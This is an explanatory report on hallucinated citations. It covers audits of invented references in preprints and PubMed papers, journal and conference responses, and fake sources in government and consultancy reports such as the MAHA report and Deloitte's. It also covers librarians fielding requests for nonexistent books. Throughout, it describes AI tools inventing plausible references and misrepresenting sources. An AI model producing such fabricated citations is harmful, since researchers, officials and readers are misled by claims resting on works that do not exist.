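Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. They estimated that the share of invented references in these manuscripts had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references were in manuscripts they accepted.

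Peer review removed few of the rest. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The rate of invented references was noticeably lower in journals in the top tenth by citation impact and higher in those in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

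The 85.3% excludes preprints that journals rejected, and rejection may stop many invented references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that the head of a company that sells reference-checking software says it flags about ten times as many citations in submitted manuscripts as in published ones. Alison Johnston, co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told them she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. It seems that when journals stop an invented reference, they usually do so by rejecting the manuscript, and that accepted manuscripts keep most of their references unchanged.

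### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, led the other audit after nearly publishing an invented reference himself. He told China's National Business Daily (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary, then checked all the citations because he knew such tools make them up. A journal editor still queried one of them, a reference to a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

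His team published its results in The Lancet in May 2026. The study covered 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to February 2026. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that these papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million carried a PMID. The team checked the references with a PMID and set aside the other 23%.

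CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the team identified fabricated references. Software looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref, a registry of publications, and compared the record there with the reference as printed. If the two disagreed, further filters removed harmless differences, such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the printed title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the title appeared in any of them, the reference was to a real paper but had the wrong identifier. If it appeared in none, the team classed the reference as fabricated.

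They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 two years later, and by the opening seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. As in Zhao's data, most affected papers had very few, and 91% had one or two.

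The worst case the team describes is a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of the 30 references they could check were fabricated. Each fake fitted the paper's narrow subject, credited real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. In another case, two people co-wrote 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. This suggests that some invented references come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, rather than from researchers who trusted a chatbot too much.

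Both teams date the sharpest rise to mid-2024. Topaz's team points out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with AI in 2023 would start to appear around then. This delay can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao's team found the same timing in preprints, which journals don't delay. Zhao's team suggests that AI tools had by then begun to search for literature and write the citations themselves.

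### Why the two rates differ

Over the whole period, Topaz's team classed one checked reference in 24,000 as fabricated. Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was 0.27%, or one in 370. Part of the gap arises because the Lancet figure from Topaz's team includes 2023, when invented references were still rare. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of checked references, still about a twentieth of Zhao's figure for much the same collection.

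The main reason is probably that Topaz's team left 23% of references unchecked, including any invented ones without a PMID. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it carried another paper's. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe the fakes as nonexistent titles with identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. If the unchecked group held nearly all the fakes in Zhao's estimate, a little over 1% of that group would be invented, which is plausible.

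A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* argues that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers' or PubMed Central's own software probably added most of the PMIDs on invented references by loose matching. Nobody seems to have tested this theory, but it would explain why so few invented references had a PMID. The commenter also searched for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and reports more than 300 suspicious articles.

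The teams also counted different things. Topaz's team classed references one by one and counted a reference as fabricated only if it failed several tests. They report a precision of 91%, meaning about nine in every hundred references they classed as fabricated may be real. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

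Zhao's team counted any excess of titles that matched nothing, with or without an identifier. Their count probably includes some corrupted citations. Naddaf and Quill point out that authors in a hurry sometimes use a model to format a reference list and don't notice that it has reworded the titles. Zhao's software would classify a real paper as nonexistent if its title had been thoroughly reworded.

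Nature's own analysis, which Naddaf and Quill report, produced an estimate closer to Zhao's. A company called Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers, and Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, compared with 0.2% of papers in the Lancet audit for the same year. The 1.6% is a minimum, because several hundred other publications also carried some risk and nobody checked them by hand. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 would contain an invalid reference. The Lancet figure is best read as a count of cases that a team could identify individually, and the true number is probably many times higher.

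### Whether the references matter to the findings

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" in an interview with Retraction Watch. He objected that it counts all invented references alike, whether or not a paper's conclusions depend on them.

Hosseini had worked out the distinction two months earlier with David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) ask when an invented reference breaks the US government's rules on research misconduct. The rules define fabrication as making up data or results, and a US government definition of data covers only what is "necessary to validate research findings". Most references don't meet that description because they credit earlier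 researchers, give background or justify a method, and an experiment's results stay the same if one of them is false.

Review articles and bibliometric studies, which measure patterns in the literature, are different because publications are their data. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of 100 articles on a drug, five of which mention a certain side effect. If a model invented those five, the reviewer has made up the evidence for the side effect. Misconduct also requires that the researcher acted at least recklessly, meaning with indifference to a known risk. Resnik and Hosseini think anyone who leaves a model's references unchecked is reckless, since the risk is so well known.

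The objection is right that the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit should not be read as 2,810 unsound studies. But Topaz's team also found that fabricated references were more common in review articles, where Resnik and Hosseini think they matter most, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers. Reviews' longer reference lists may explain part of the difference, because the rate is per paper. Nobody has yet counted how many invented references support a finding, and such a count would answer Hosseini directly.

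Editors disagree, for much the same reason, about what to do with affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, wrote in The Lancet that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted because its authors are responsible for all of it. Resnik would base the decision on the citation's role in the paper. Topaz agrees, and told Retraction Watch that a correction is more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings, but he would retract a paper like the one in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

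Hosseini considers citations that misrepresent real works a bigger problem than invented ones, and the figures show that they are more common. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, about half of them seriously. Even SSRN's 1.91% is small by comparison. Neither audit could detect citations that misrepresent real works.

### How an invented reference spreads

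Google Scholar lists both works it has found itself and works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. An invented article can therefore get its own entry once a paper cites it. Someone who searches for the title to check it may take the entry as confirmation and cite the article too. Zhao and colleagues looked for references that matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The number of such references has grown steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Each new entry makes it harder to check references by searching for them, including for Zhao's own software.

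Invented references can also spread to indexes of authors. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports preliminary research that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to people who appear to be fictitious.

When the same invented title appears in several papers, copying is a more likely cause than several models inventing it independently. Topaz and colleagues gave language models 50 published passages that had contained a fabricated reference and asked them to supply the missing reference. The models often invented a reference, but rarely the same one.

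A false claim can also spread without its false reference. If a review supports a statement with an invented study and a later paper cites the review, every reference in the later paper may be real, and a reference checker would then find nothing wrong. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, warns that this is especially risky in reviews and other summaries of evidence, where authors can repeat one unreliable paper until it looks like a consensus. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says, without giving numbers, that other papers have already cited some of the fakes and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

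Language models may add to the problem, because developers often train them on open-access papers. A model that learns an invented reference from several papers could then repeat it as accurately as a real one. This is still a prediction, and Zhao and colleagues offer no example of it.

### Penalties, corrections and apologies

As of February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit and had responded in some way to about 45. Since then, preprint servers, conferences and journals have mostly focused on new submissions.

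In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors who post unchecked AI output. FlowingData (2026) quotes the principle that each author "takes full responsibility" for a paper's contents, however the authors produced them. Authors face a one-year ban if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output, such as a hallucinated reference or a chatbot's leftover remarks. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them first. The Next Web calls this the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. Tay notes that Dietterich announced it in posts on X and not on a formal arXiv page, though he also explained it in an interview with Nature.

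Dietterich argued, much as Bauchner and Rivara did, that if the authors didn't check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The main doubt is whether the ban can be enforced, as reflected in the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Zhao's figures give some support to this doubt, since moderators let through more than three-quarters of invented references before the ban. Someone also still has to search for each suspicious work and show that it doesn't exist. The ban could still deter authors who post often, because they would have the most to lose.

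Computer-science conferences have had to act quickly, partly because invented references in their papers have increased so fast. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences, which found that the share with a potentially hallucinated citation rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on teaching computing, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

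The organisers of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, told Naddaf and Quill that the company GPTZero had flagged citations in about 1,000 submissions. The organisers rejected every submission in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference but wouldn't say how many there were. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers while checking the final versions. Its chairs issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review.

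Journals follow different rules, even within one company. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated citations. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject a manuscript or ask for a revision, depending on whether the errors affect its conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Johnston, whose journal belongs to Taylor & Francis, goes further and bars the authors from resubmitting the work. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it doesn't automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and is for the author's institution to judge. Several publishers are testing software that screens reference lists.

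Retractions so far have mostly involved papers with many invented references. According to Tay, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. It also retracted an article on bowel surgery in which a librarian had found that 12 of 14 references did not exist. 李 and 梅 describe a study of fertility in Hong Kong that its journal retracted in December 2025, after which the senior author gave up his post as an associate dean. They also describe an article on biased medical algorithms by an American high-school student, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted in May 2026 after finding unchecked AI-generated references and signs that someone had manipulated the peer review.

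Editors are supposed to catch invented references in other people's work, but there may be nobody else to catch them in an editorial. In May 2026 the two editors and deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial there about attacks on academic freedom. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reported that at least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some credited real scholars with articles they hadn't written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors to explain and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their answers did not resolve its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

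Scholars who get credit for works they didn't write usually find out by chance, if at all. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dentistry article had cited a work under his name that he didn't recognise. According to Naddaf and Quill, the title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed Nature as the journal and gave a DOI (a registered code for a paper) that did not lead to the preprint. One of the article's authors said that the reference was suggested by a language model and did not affect the conclusions. The journal that published the article corrected it in March 2026.

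In the same month, after *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article with invented references, its editor wrote to the six scholars the article had falsely cited, much as Castel had made the lawyers in Mata write to the judges. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) quotes one of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson. She had often seen invented citations in students' work but was surprised to find one involving her own. She praised the editor's "exceptionally thoughtful and caring manner" and said she suspected that most hallucinated citations never come to light.

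## Invented sources in government and consultancy reports

Governments and consulting firms often publish reports that only their own staff have checked, whereas an opposing lawyer may catch an invented source in a court brief and a reviewer may catch one in a journal article. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, academics and a software company found invented sources in several of these reports, including a White House report on children's health, a review of Australia's welfare penalties and a draft national policy on AI.

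### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a commission of US cabinet officials and government scientists published a report on the causes of chronic illness in American children. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. led the commission and promoted its work as "gold-standard" science. A week later two reporters wrote in NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not seem to exist.

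The reporters looked through journals' tables of contents and contacted the people named as authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, supposedly the first author of a paper on adolescents in *JAMA Pediatrics*, told them she had studied the subject but had not written the paper. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing a paper on the overuse of steroids for asthma or ever working with its other supposed authors. A university spokesperson said the psychiatrist Robert Findling had not written an article on drug advertising credited to him. The lead author named on a second article on drug advertising does not appear to be a researcher in the field.

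In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) agrees that these four papers do not exist, but says the other three problem citations misrepresent real articles.

The Washington Post found the text "oaicite" in some of the report's links, according to the Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. ChatGPT users have seen this text in the chatbot's output, so it is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to collect references. But one of these markers was attached to a link to a real New York Times product guide, so the markers alone do not prove that ChatGPT invented the missing studies. When reporters asked whether the commission had used AI, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred them to the health department, which did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

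Leavitt blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the substance of the report. Formatting issues could explain many of the report's broken links and wrong issue numbers, but they cannot explain why it cited a study credited to people who never worked together.

The White House replaced all seven references within about a day. Tuquero compared the claims before and after:

| Subject | Claim that cited an invented study | After the correction |
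|---|---|---|
| Adolescents' mental health | 20–25% reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | A real report by the health research group KFF, with figures of 21% and 17% |
| Asthma drugs | Doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild cases | "Evidence of overprescription", with no figures |
| Drug advertising | Advertising linked to "inappropriate parental requests for antidepressants" | Advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use, citing a study of data from 1994 to 2001 |

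The first claim was therefore barely affected, while the other two became weaker. The government's defence is fair in the limited sense that the whole report, which also blames diet, chemicals and screen time for children's poor health, could not have depended on seven of its 522 references.

The defence is weaker for the real studies. The report cited one review to show that therapy works as well as psychiatric drugs or better, but a statistician on the review told NOTUS that it did not cover therapy. The White House replaced it with a paper by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said that the paper covered only adults and was "not usable in adolescents". NOTUS counted at least 18 changed citations and found that several of the new ones still did not support the text. Farber objected again because the new asthma reference used his real study of one insurance programme in Texas to describe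 the whole country. The corrections mostly replaced fabricated citations with real ones without ensuring that the claims were right.

Readers of the corrected version could not see what had changed. An earlier update had marked corrections in five citations, but the White House removed those notes as reporters found more errors. The epidemiologist David Michaels pointed out that noting corrections is basic practice at scientific journals. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, wanted the government to discard the report.

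### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties, such as pausing someone's payments. Deloitte compared the system's code with the law and the department's policies. The department published the report, which cost about A$440,000, in July 2025.

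Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and told journalists, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a reporter sent the department a list of suspicious references. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary responsible for the work, forwarded the list to Deloitte (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*).

The list included two books credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university as Rudge. She confirmed that neither existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. It used the article to support advice on modular software design, but the article is about the conditions that governments attach to welfare.

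The report also quoted two nonexistent paragraphs from a judgment in Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case about "robodebt", the government's earlier automated debt recovery scheme. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that Deloitte removed the quotation, which it had credited to a judge whose name it misspelled. It also removed a dozen references to Crawford's supposed works and two to a nonexistent report credited to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor.

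Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance, which manages the government's list of approved consultants. Just before finishing the report, Deloitte staff gave AI tools a full source list and draft citations and told them to complete the citations in a standard style. They also asked the tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case. Staff then corrected some errors in the output but missed others. As with the retracted PNAS commentary, they had treated formatting as clerical work, although an instruction to complete a citation lets a model supply whatever is missing.

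The letter also claimed that Deloitte had told the employment department what caused the errors. Rishniw replied that the firm had never mentioned AI as the cause. Her department had approved one AI tool, for analysing computer code. Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw demanded a refund of the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the total. A Finance official confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing in October, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

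When the department published Deloitte's corrected report on 3 October, the new disclosure covered only the approved tool for code analysis, not the tools used on the citations and the court case. Rudge called the disclosure "a confession" that AI had done the core analysis, and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. The letters, which the government later released, suggest that the errors had a different source. This weakens Rudge's argument, which he based on Deloitte's incomplete disclosure.

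Deloitte and the department both maintained that the findings stood. This is a good defence of the technical findings, such as undetected defects and poor documentation, because they came from examining the system and legal sources could not have confirmed or refuted them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful. The defence is less convincing for the legal passages, because Deloitte's task included comparing the system with the law and Deloitte had made up part of a judgment. No outsider confirmed that the findings were sound. Deloitte described its second check as independent, but its own chief risk officer directed it. The department published another set of corrections on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

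Deloitte faced similar complaints in Canada over a 526-page report on health workers, for which the province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid almost C$1.6 million. MY-CPE's *The puzzle behind Deloitte and AI generated citations* describes nonexistent references and academics credited with research they had not done. A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, according to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group.

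### The policy that South Africa withdrew

South Africa's government responded more drastically to invented citations than the US or Australian government did. On 10 April 2026 it published a draft national policy on AI, which the Cabinet had already approved, and gave the public two months to comment. The news site News24 contacted the editors of three real journals cited in the draft, including *AI & Society*, and all of them confirmed that they had never published the cited articles, according to The Next Web. Techdirt reported that Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of court cases, found at least four citations to nonexistent sources using software he had built to look for them.

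The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* reports that an internal review had confirmed the draft cited fictitious sources. Malatsi thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. IT-Online quotes him calling this an "unacceptable lapse". He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and checking the document.

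A civil rights group, Article One, counted at least six AI inventions among the 67 sources, or about 9%, compared with 1.3% in the American report, according to Scroll.in. Scroll.in describes the withdrawal as the first by any government over AI hallucinations. None of the coverage identifies a proposal in the draft that depended on an invented article, so Malatsi could have tried the American defence and replaced the references. Instead, he said the references had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft. The draft was also easier to withdraw than a finished report, because the policy was not yet in force and the consultation had six weeks left.

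### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, examined the report in June 2026. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero judged only five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Of the rest, 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace.

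Most of the identifiable errors were corrupted citations. GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in finding hallucinations, applies that term to many of them, but a reader could still find the source behind most. More seriously, the sources often did not support the text. GPTZero compared 33 traceable sources with KPMG's claims and judged that 12 supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not.

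KPMG described a Japanese railway, JR East, as using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruption. The nearest match for the citation was a 2019 press release with no mention of AI. The "agents" in the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human employees. The Financial Times checked GPTZero's findings with the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed what KPMG had written about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*.

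KPMG used the case studies as evidence that businesses around the world already used AI agents in these ways, so that conclusion depended on the faulty sources. The report also summarised KPMG's long-running study of customer experience. All 45 citations were in the country case studies section, so the errors do not discredit the survey results.

KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an investigation, as ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims* notes. By then the report had been online for eight months. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered it, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it in their answers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) states that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used or how much of the work it did.

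Other respected organisations have had the same problem. The accounting firm EY withdrew a report over AI-generated errors, and GPTZero found false citations in four reports by PwC Middle East, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

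### New terms for government consultants

Australia already had contract clauses on AI when Deloitte delivered its report. *New model clauses for AI* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) described a set that the government's Digital Transformation Agency had just issued. The clauses covered suppliers who use AI to provide a service and were optional for departments.

After the Deloitte case, the Department of Finance rewrote the standard documents for two lists of approved suppliers, one of which the employment department had used to hire Deloitte. A department must now decide whether suppliers may use AI. If it allows this, bidders must explain which systems they will use, how and to what extent. Under the contract, the supplier may use only systems the department has approved, and must check the output and keep detailed records.

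Under these terms, Deloitte's use of unapproved tools to complete citations would be a clear breach, and its records would help show where each error came from. The duty to check offers less protection, because Deloitte's staff had already checked the output and missed the errors. The duties the department lists apply to the use of AI, not to the references themselves, as Florida's new court rule does.

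The government also planned a clause that would keep consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set early 2026 as the date for adding new AI terms to the wider set of standard government contracts. The work was still under way in May, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026).

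On 17 November 2025, new procurement rules began requiring officials to consider a supplier's ethical conduct before awarding a contract. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) does not present the rules as a response to errors made with AI. They could still affect firms like Deloitte, which could lose more from missing out on future contracts than from refunding less than A$100,000. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that officials told senators in December 2025 that they were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. Officials could also seek more money from Deloitte if they found that it had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers, according to an Australian Financial Review article that Media Dragon (2025) reposted.

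Rishniw demanded the refund mainly on the ground that the final payment depended on a report that met professional standards. She did not need a special clause on AI to do this.

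## Requests to libraries and archives for works that do not exist

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same list, and readers began asking libraries for the books.

### The summer reading list

The list appeared in "Heat Index", a special section that both papers had licensed from King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, had used AI to produce the list. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, he says he couldn't believe he had missed the error "because it's so obvious". Fortune (2025) reports that he hadn't double-checked what the AI gave him.

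The fake entries credited living novelists with books that suited them. The list attributed *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious, to Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*. It attributed a family saga with magical realism and rising seas to Isabel Allende. According to Vice, the list also credited Taylor Jenkins Reid and Maggie O'Farrell with novels they had not written.

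The list carried no byline, so readers could not tell who was responsible for it. In an email quoted in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, Buscaglia wrote that the Sun-Times trusts "that the content they purchase is accurate". Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem* reports that the paper's chief executive thought it equally unacceptable that the paper had not told readers the section came from outside its newsroom. The paper did not charge subscribers for that edition. King Features fired Buscaglia, saying he had not disclosed his use of AI. AP's *Fictional fiction* reports that both newspapers removed the section from their digital editions and checked the rest of it for false material.

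By then people had the printed copy. "We had people coming into the library and asking for those authors," the reference librarian Eddie Kristan told 404 Media, in an interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. He had received requests for nonexistent books since late 2022, but now several people wanted the same ones. This was unusual because models rarely invent the same reference twice, as Topaz's team found with medical papers. A reader who had seen *The Last Algorithm* in a newspaper's list would also have had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

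Kristan first searches his own library's catalogue for a title, then WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. If an ordinary book is in neither, he starts to suspect that AI invented it. He may still find that it exists on Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, which also sells AI-generated books.

### Warnings from archives

In late 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives many historians use, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may produce "invented catalogue numbers", descriptions of documents that don't exist, and references to platforms that never existed. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, cites as examples a *Journal of International Relief* and an International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

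One claim in the notice, that chatbots "cannot indicate that no information exists", is too strong, because some models do decline to answer. But when a model confidently gives a catalogue number, a researcher can't tell from the number whether the record is real.

The ICRC also tells readers that a missing reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". The document may be in another institution, the citation may be incomplete, or a chatbot may have made it up. Chris Moran worried about the same suspicion when the Guardian could not find an article in its own records. Archives may find this suspicion harder to dispel because they do restrict access to some sensitive material.

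Sarah Falls, who heads researcher services at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that ChatGPT generates about 15% of the library's emailed reference questions. Some of these cite invented books, articles or historical documents. This is one library's estimate, and Vergano doesn't explain how the staff recognise a question that a chatbot wrote. The figure also includes questions about real records, so the share of emails asking for something that doesn't exist could be much lower.

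### Whether patrons believe the librarian

In September and October 2025 the Library Freedom Project, a group that trains American librarians in the ethics of technology, surveyed library workers about AI and received 555 responses. *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026) presents preliminary findings. Respondents described patrons who asked for hallucinated materials and had an "unquestioning belief in AI summaries". They also said patrons were less likely to ask a librarian for help and more likely to dismiss the library's chat service as AI. The group's director, Alison Macrina, told 404 Media that patrons got defensive when librarians questioned a chatbot's recommendation. Her impression was that more people now trust their preferred chatbot over a human librarian.

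The survey is weak evidence of how common this is. Guild (2025) relayed the invitation in *LFP*, which described the survey to librarians as reflecting the group's "skeptical approach" and mostly concerning AI's potential harms. Librarians with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. Wilson gives percentages for respondents' own worries (86% were concerned about inaccuracy and hallucinations) but not for what they had seen patrons do, and nobody surveyed the patrons.

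There is even less evidence that patrons suspect librarians of hiding things. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* bases its headline mainly on the ICRC's sentence about withholding information. It also credits Falls with saying that people don't believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist, but her remarks in Vergano's article don't include this. Wilson's list of findings does not mention hidden records. The ICRC presumably had a reason to deny withholding anything, but no one has shown that the suspicion is widespread.

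### Twelve missing papers out of fourteen

A patron can also bring a librarian an invented reference found in a journal article. Retraction Watch reported in March 2026 that a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England had asked Jessica Waite, a librarian there, to find two papers. They were cited in an article about the psychological effects of an ileostomy, a type of bowel surgery, in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*.

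Both references were recent, and Waite usually has no trouble finding recent papers. She looked up the journal issues in which they should have appeared and found different articles. She suspected that the two papers were not real, so she searched for everything else in the reference list. Of the 14 references, 12 did not exist, including the only two the psychologist had asked about.

Checking the cited journal issue is a better test than searching a database for the title. A database may omit a real paper or misspell its title, but an issue has a fixed table of contents. If the paper isn't listed there, the reference is wrong, but it could still be a corrupted citation to a real paper in another journal or year, so a librarian also has to search for the title and authors elsewhere.

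The article's author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft. She said AI tools had added false references as she revised the paper, and she had kept some to check later in case they were real. She then supplied a new list of 21 sources, but Retraction Watch could verify only four. Finally, she supplied a list of 25 that all appeared to be real. She said every claim in the article remained the same. A claim can be true even if its reference is false, but references usually show readers what a claim rests on, which is hard to reconcile with replacing them and leaving every claim unchanged.

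Waite reported the article to Springer Nature, which told Retraction Watch in March that it was looking into the matter. She said fake references in reputable journals made her job "so much harder", because she teaches staff how to judge sources and searches the literature for evidence to guide patients' treatment.

### Why an archive record is harder to rule out

Even for published works, librarians are cautious about saying that something doesn't exist. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University's libraries, says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she can't prove it definitively, but she can tell a patron where she would expect to find the article and that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that any citation a patron sent her referred to a real work, even if it was hard to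 get.

People made strange references long before chatbots did. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, recalls "O. Uplavici", the supposed author of an 1887 paper on dysentery. The words are Czech for "about dysentery", and someone had mistaken the title for the author's name. Jaroslav Hlava had written the paper, but the error lasted until 1938. Gizmodo describes a Middlesex University professor who in 2017 found at least 400 papers citing an article that had never existed and was essentially filler text. A librarian who can't find a work therefore has to consider human error as well as AI.

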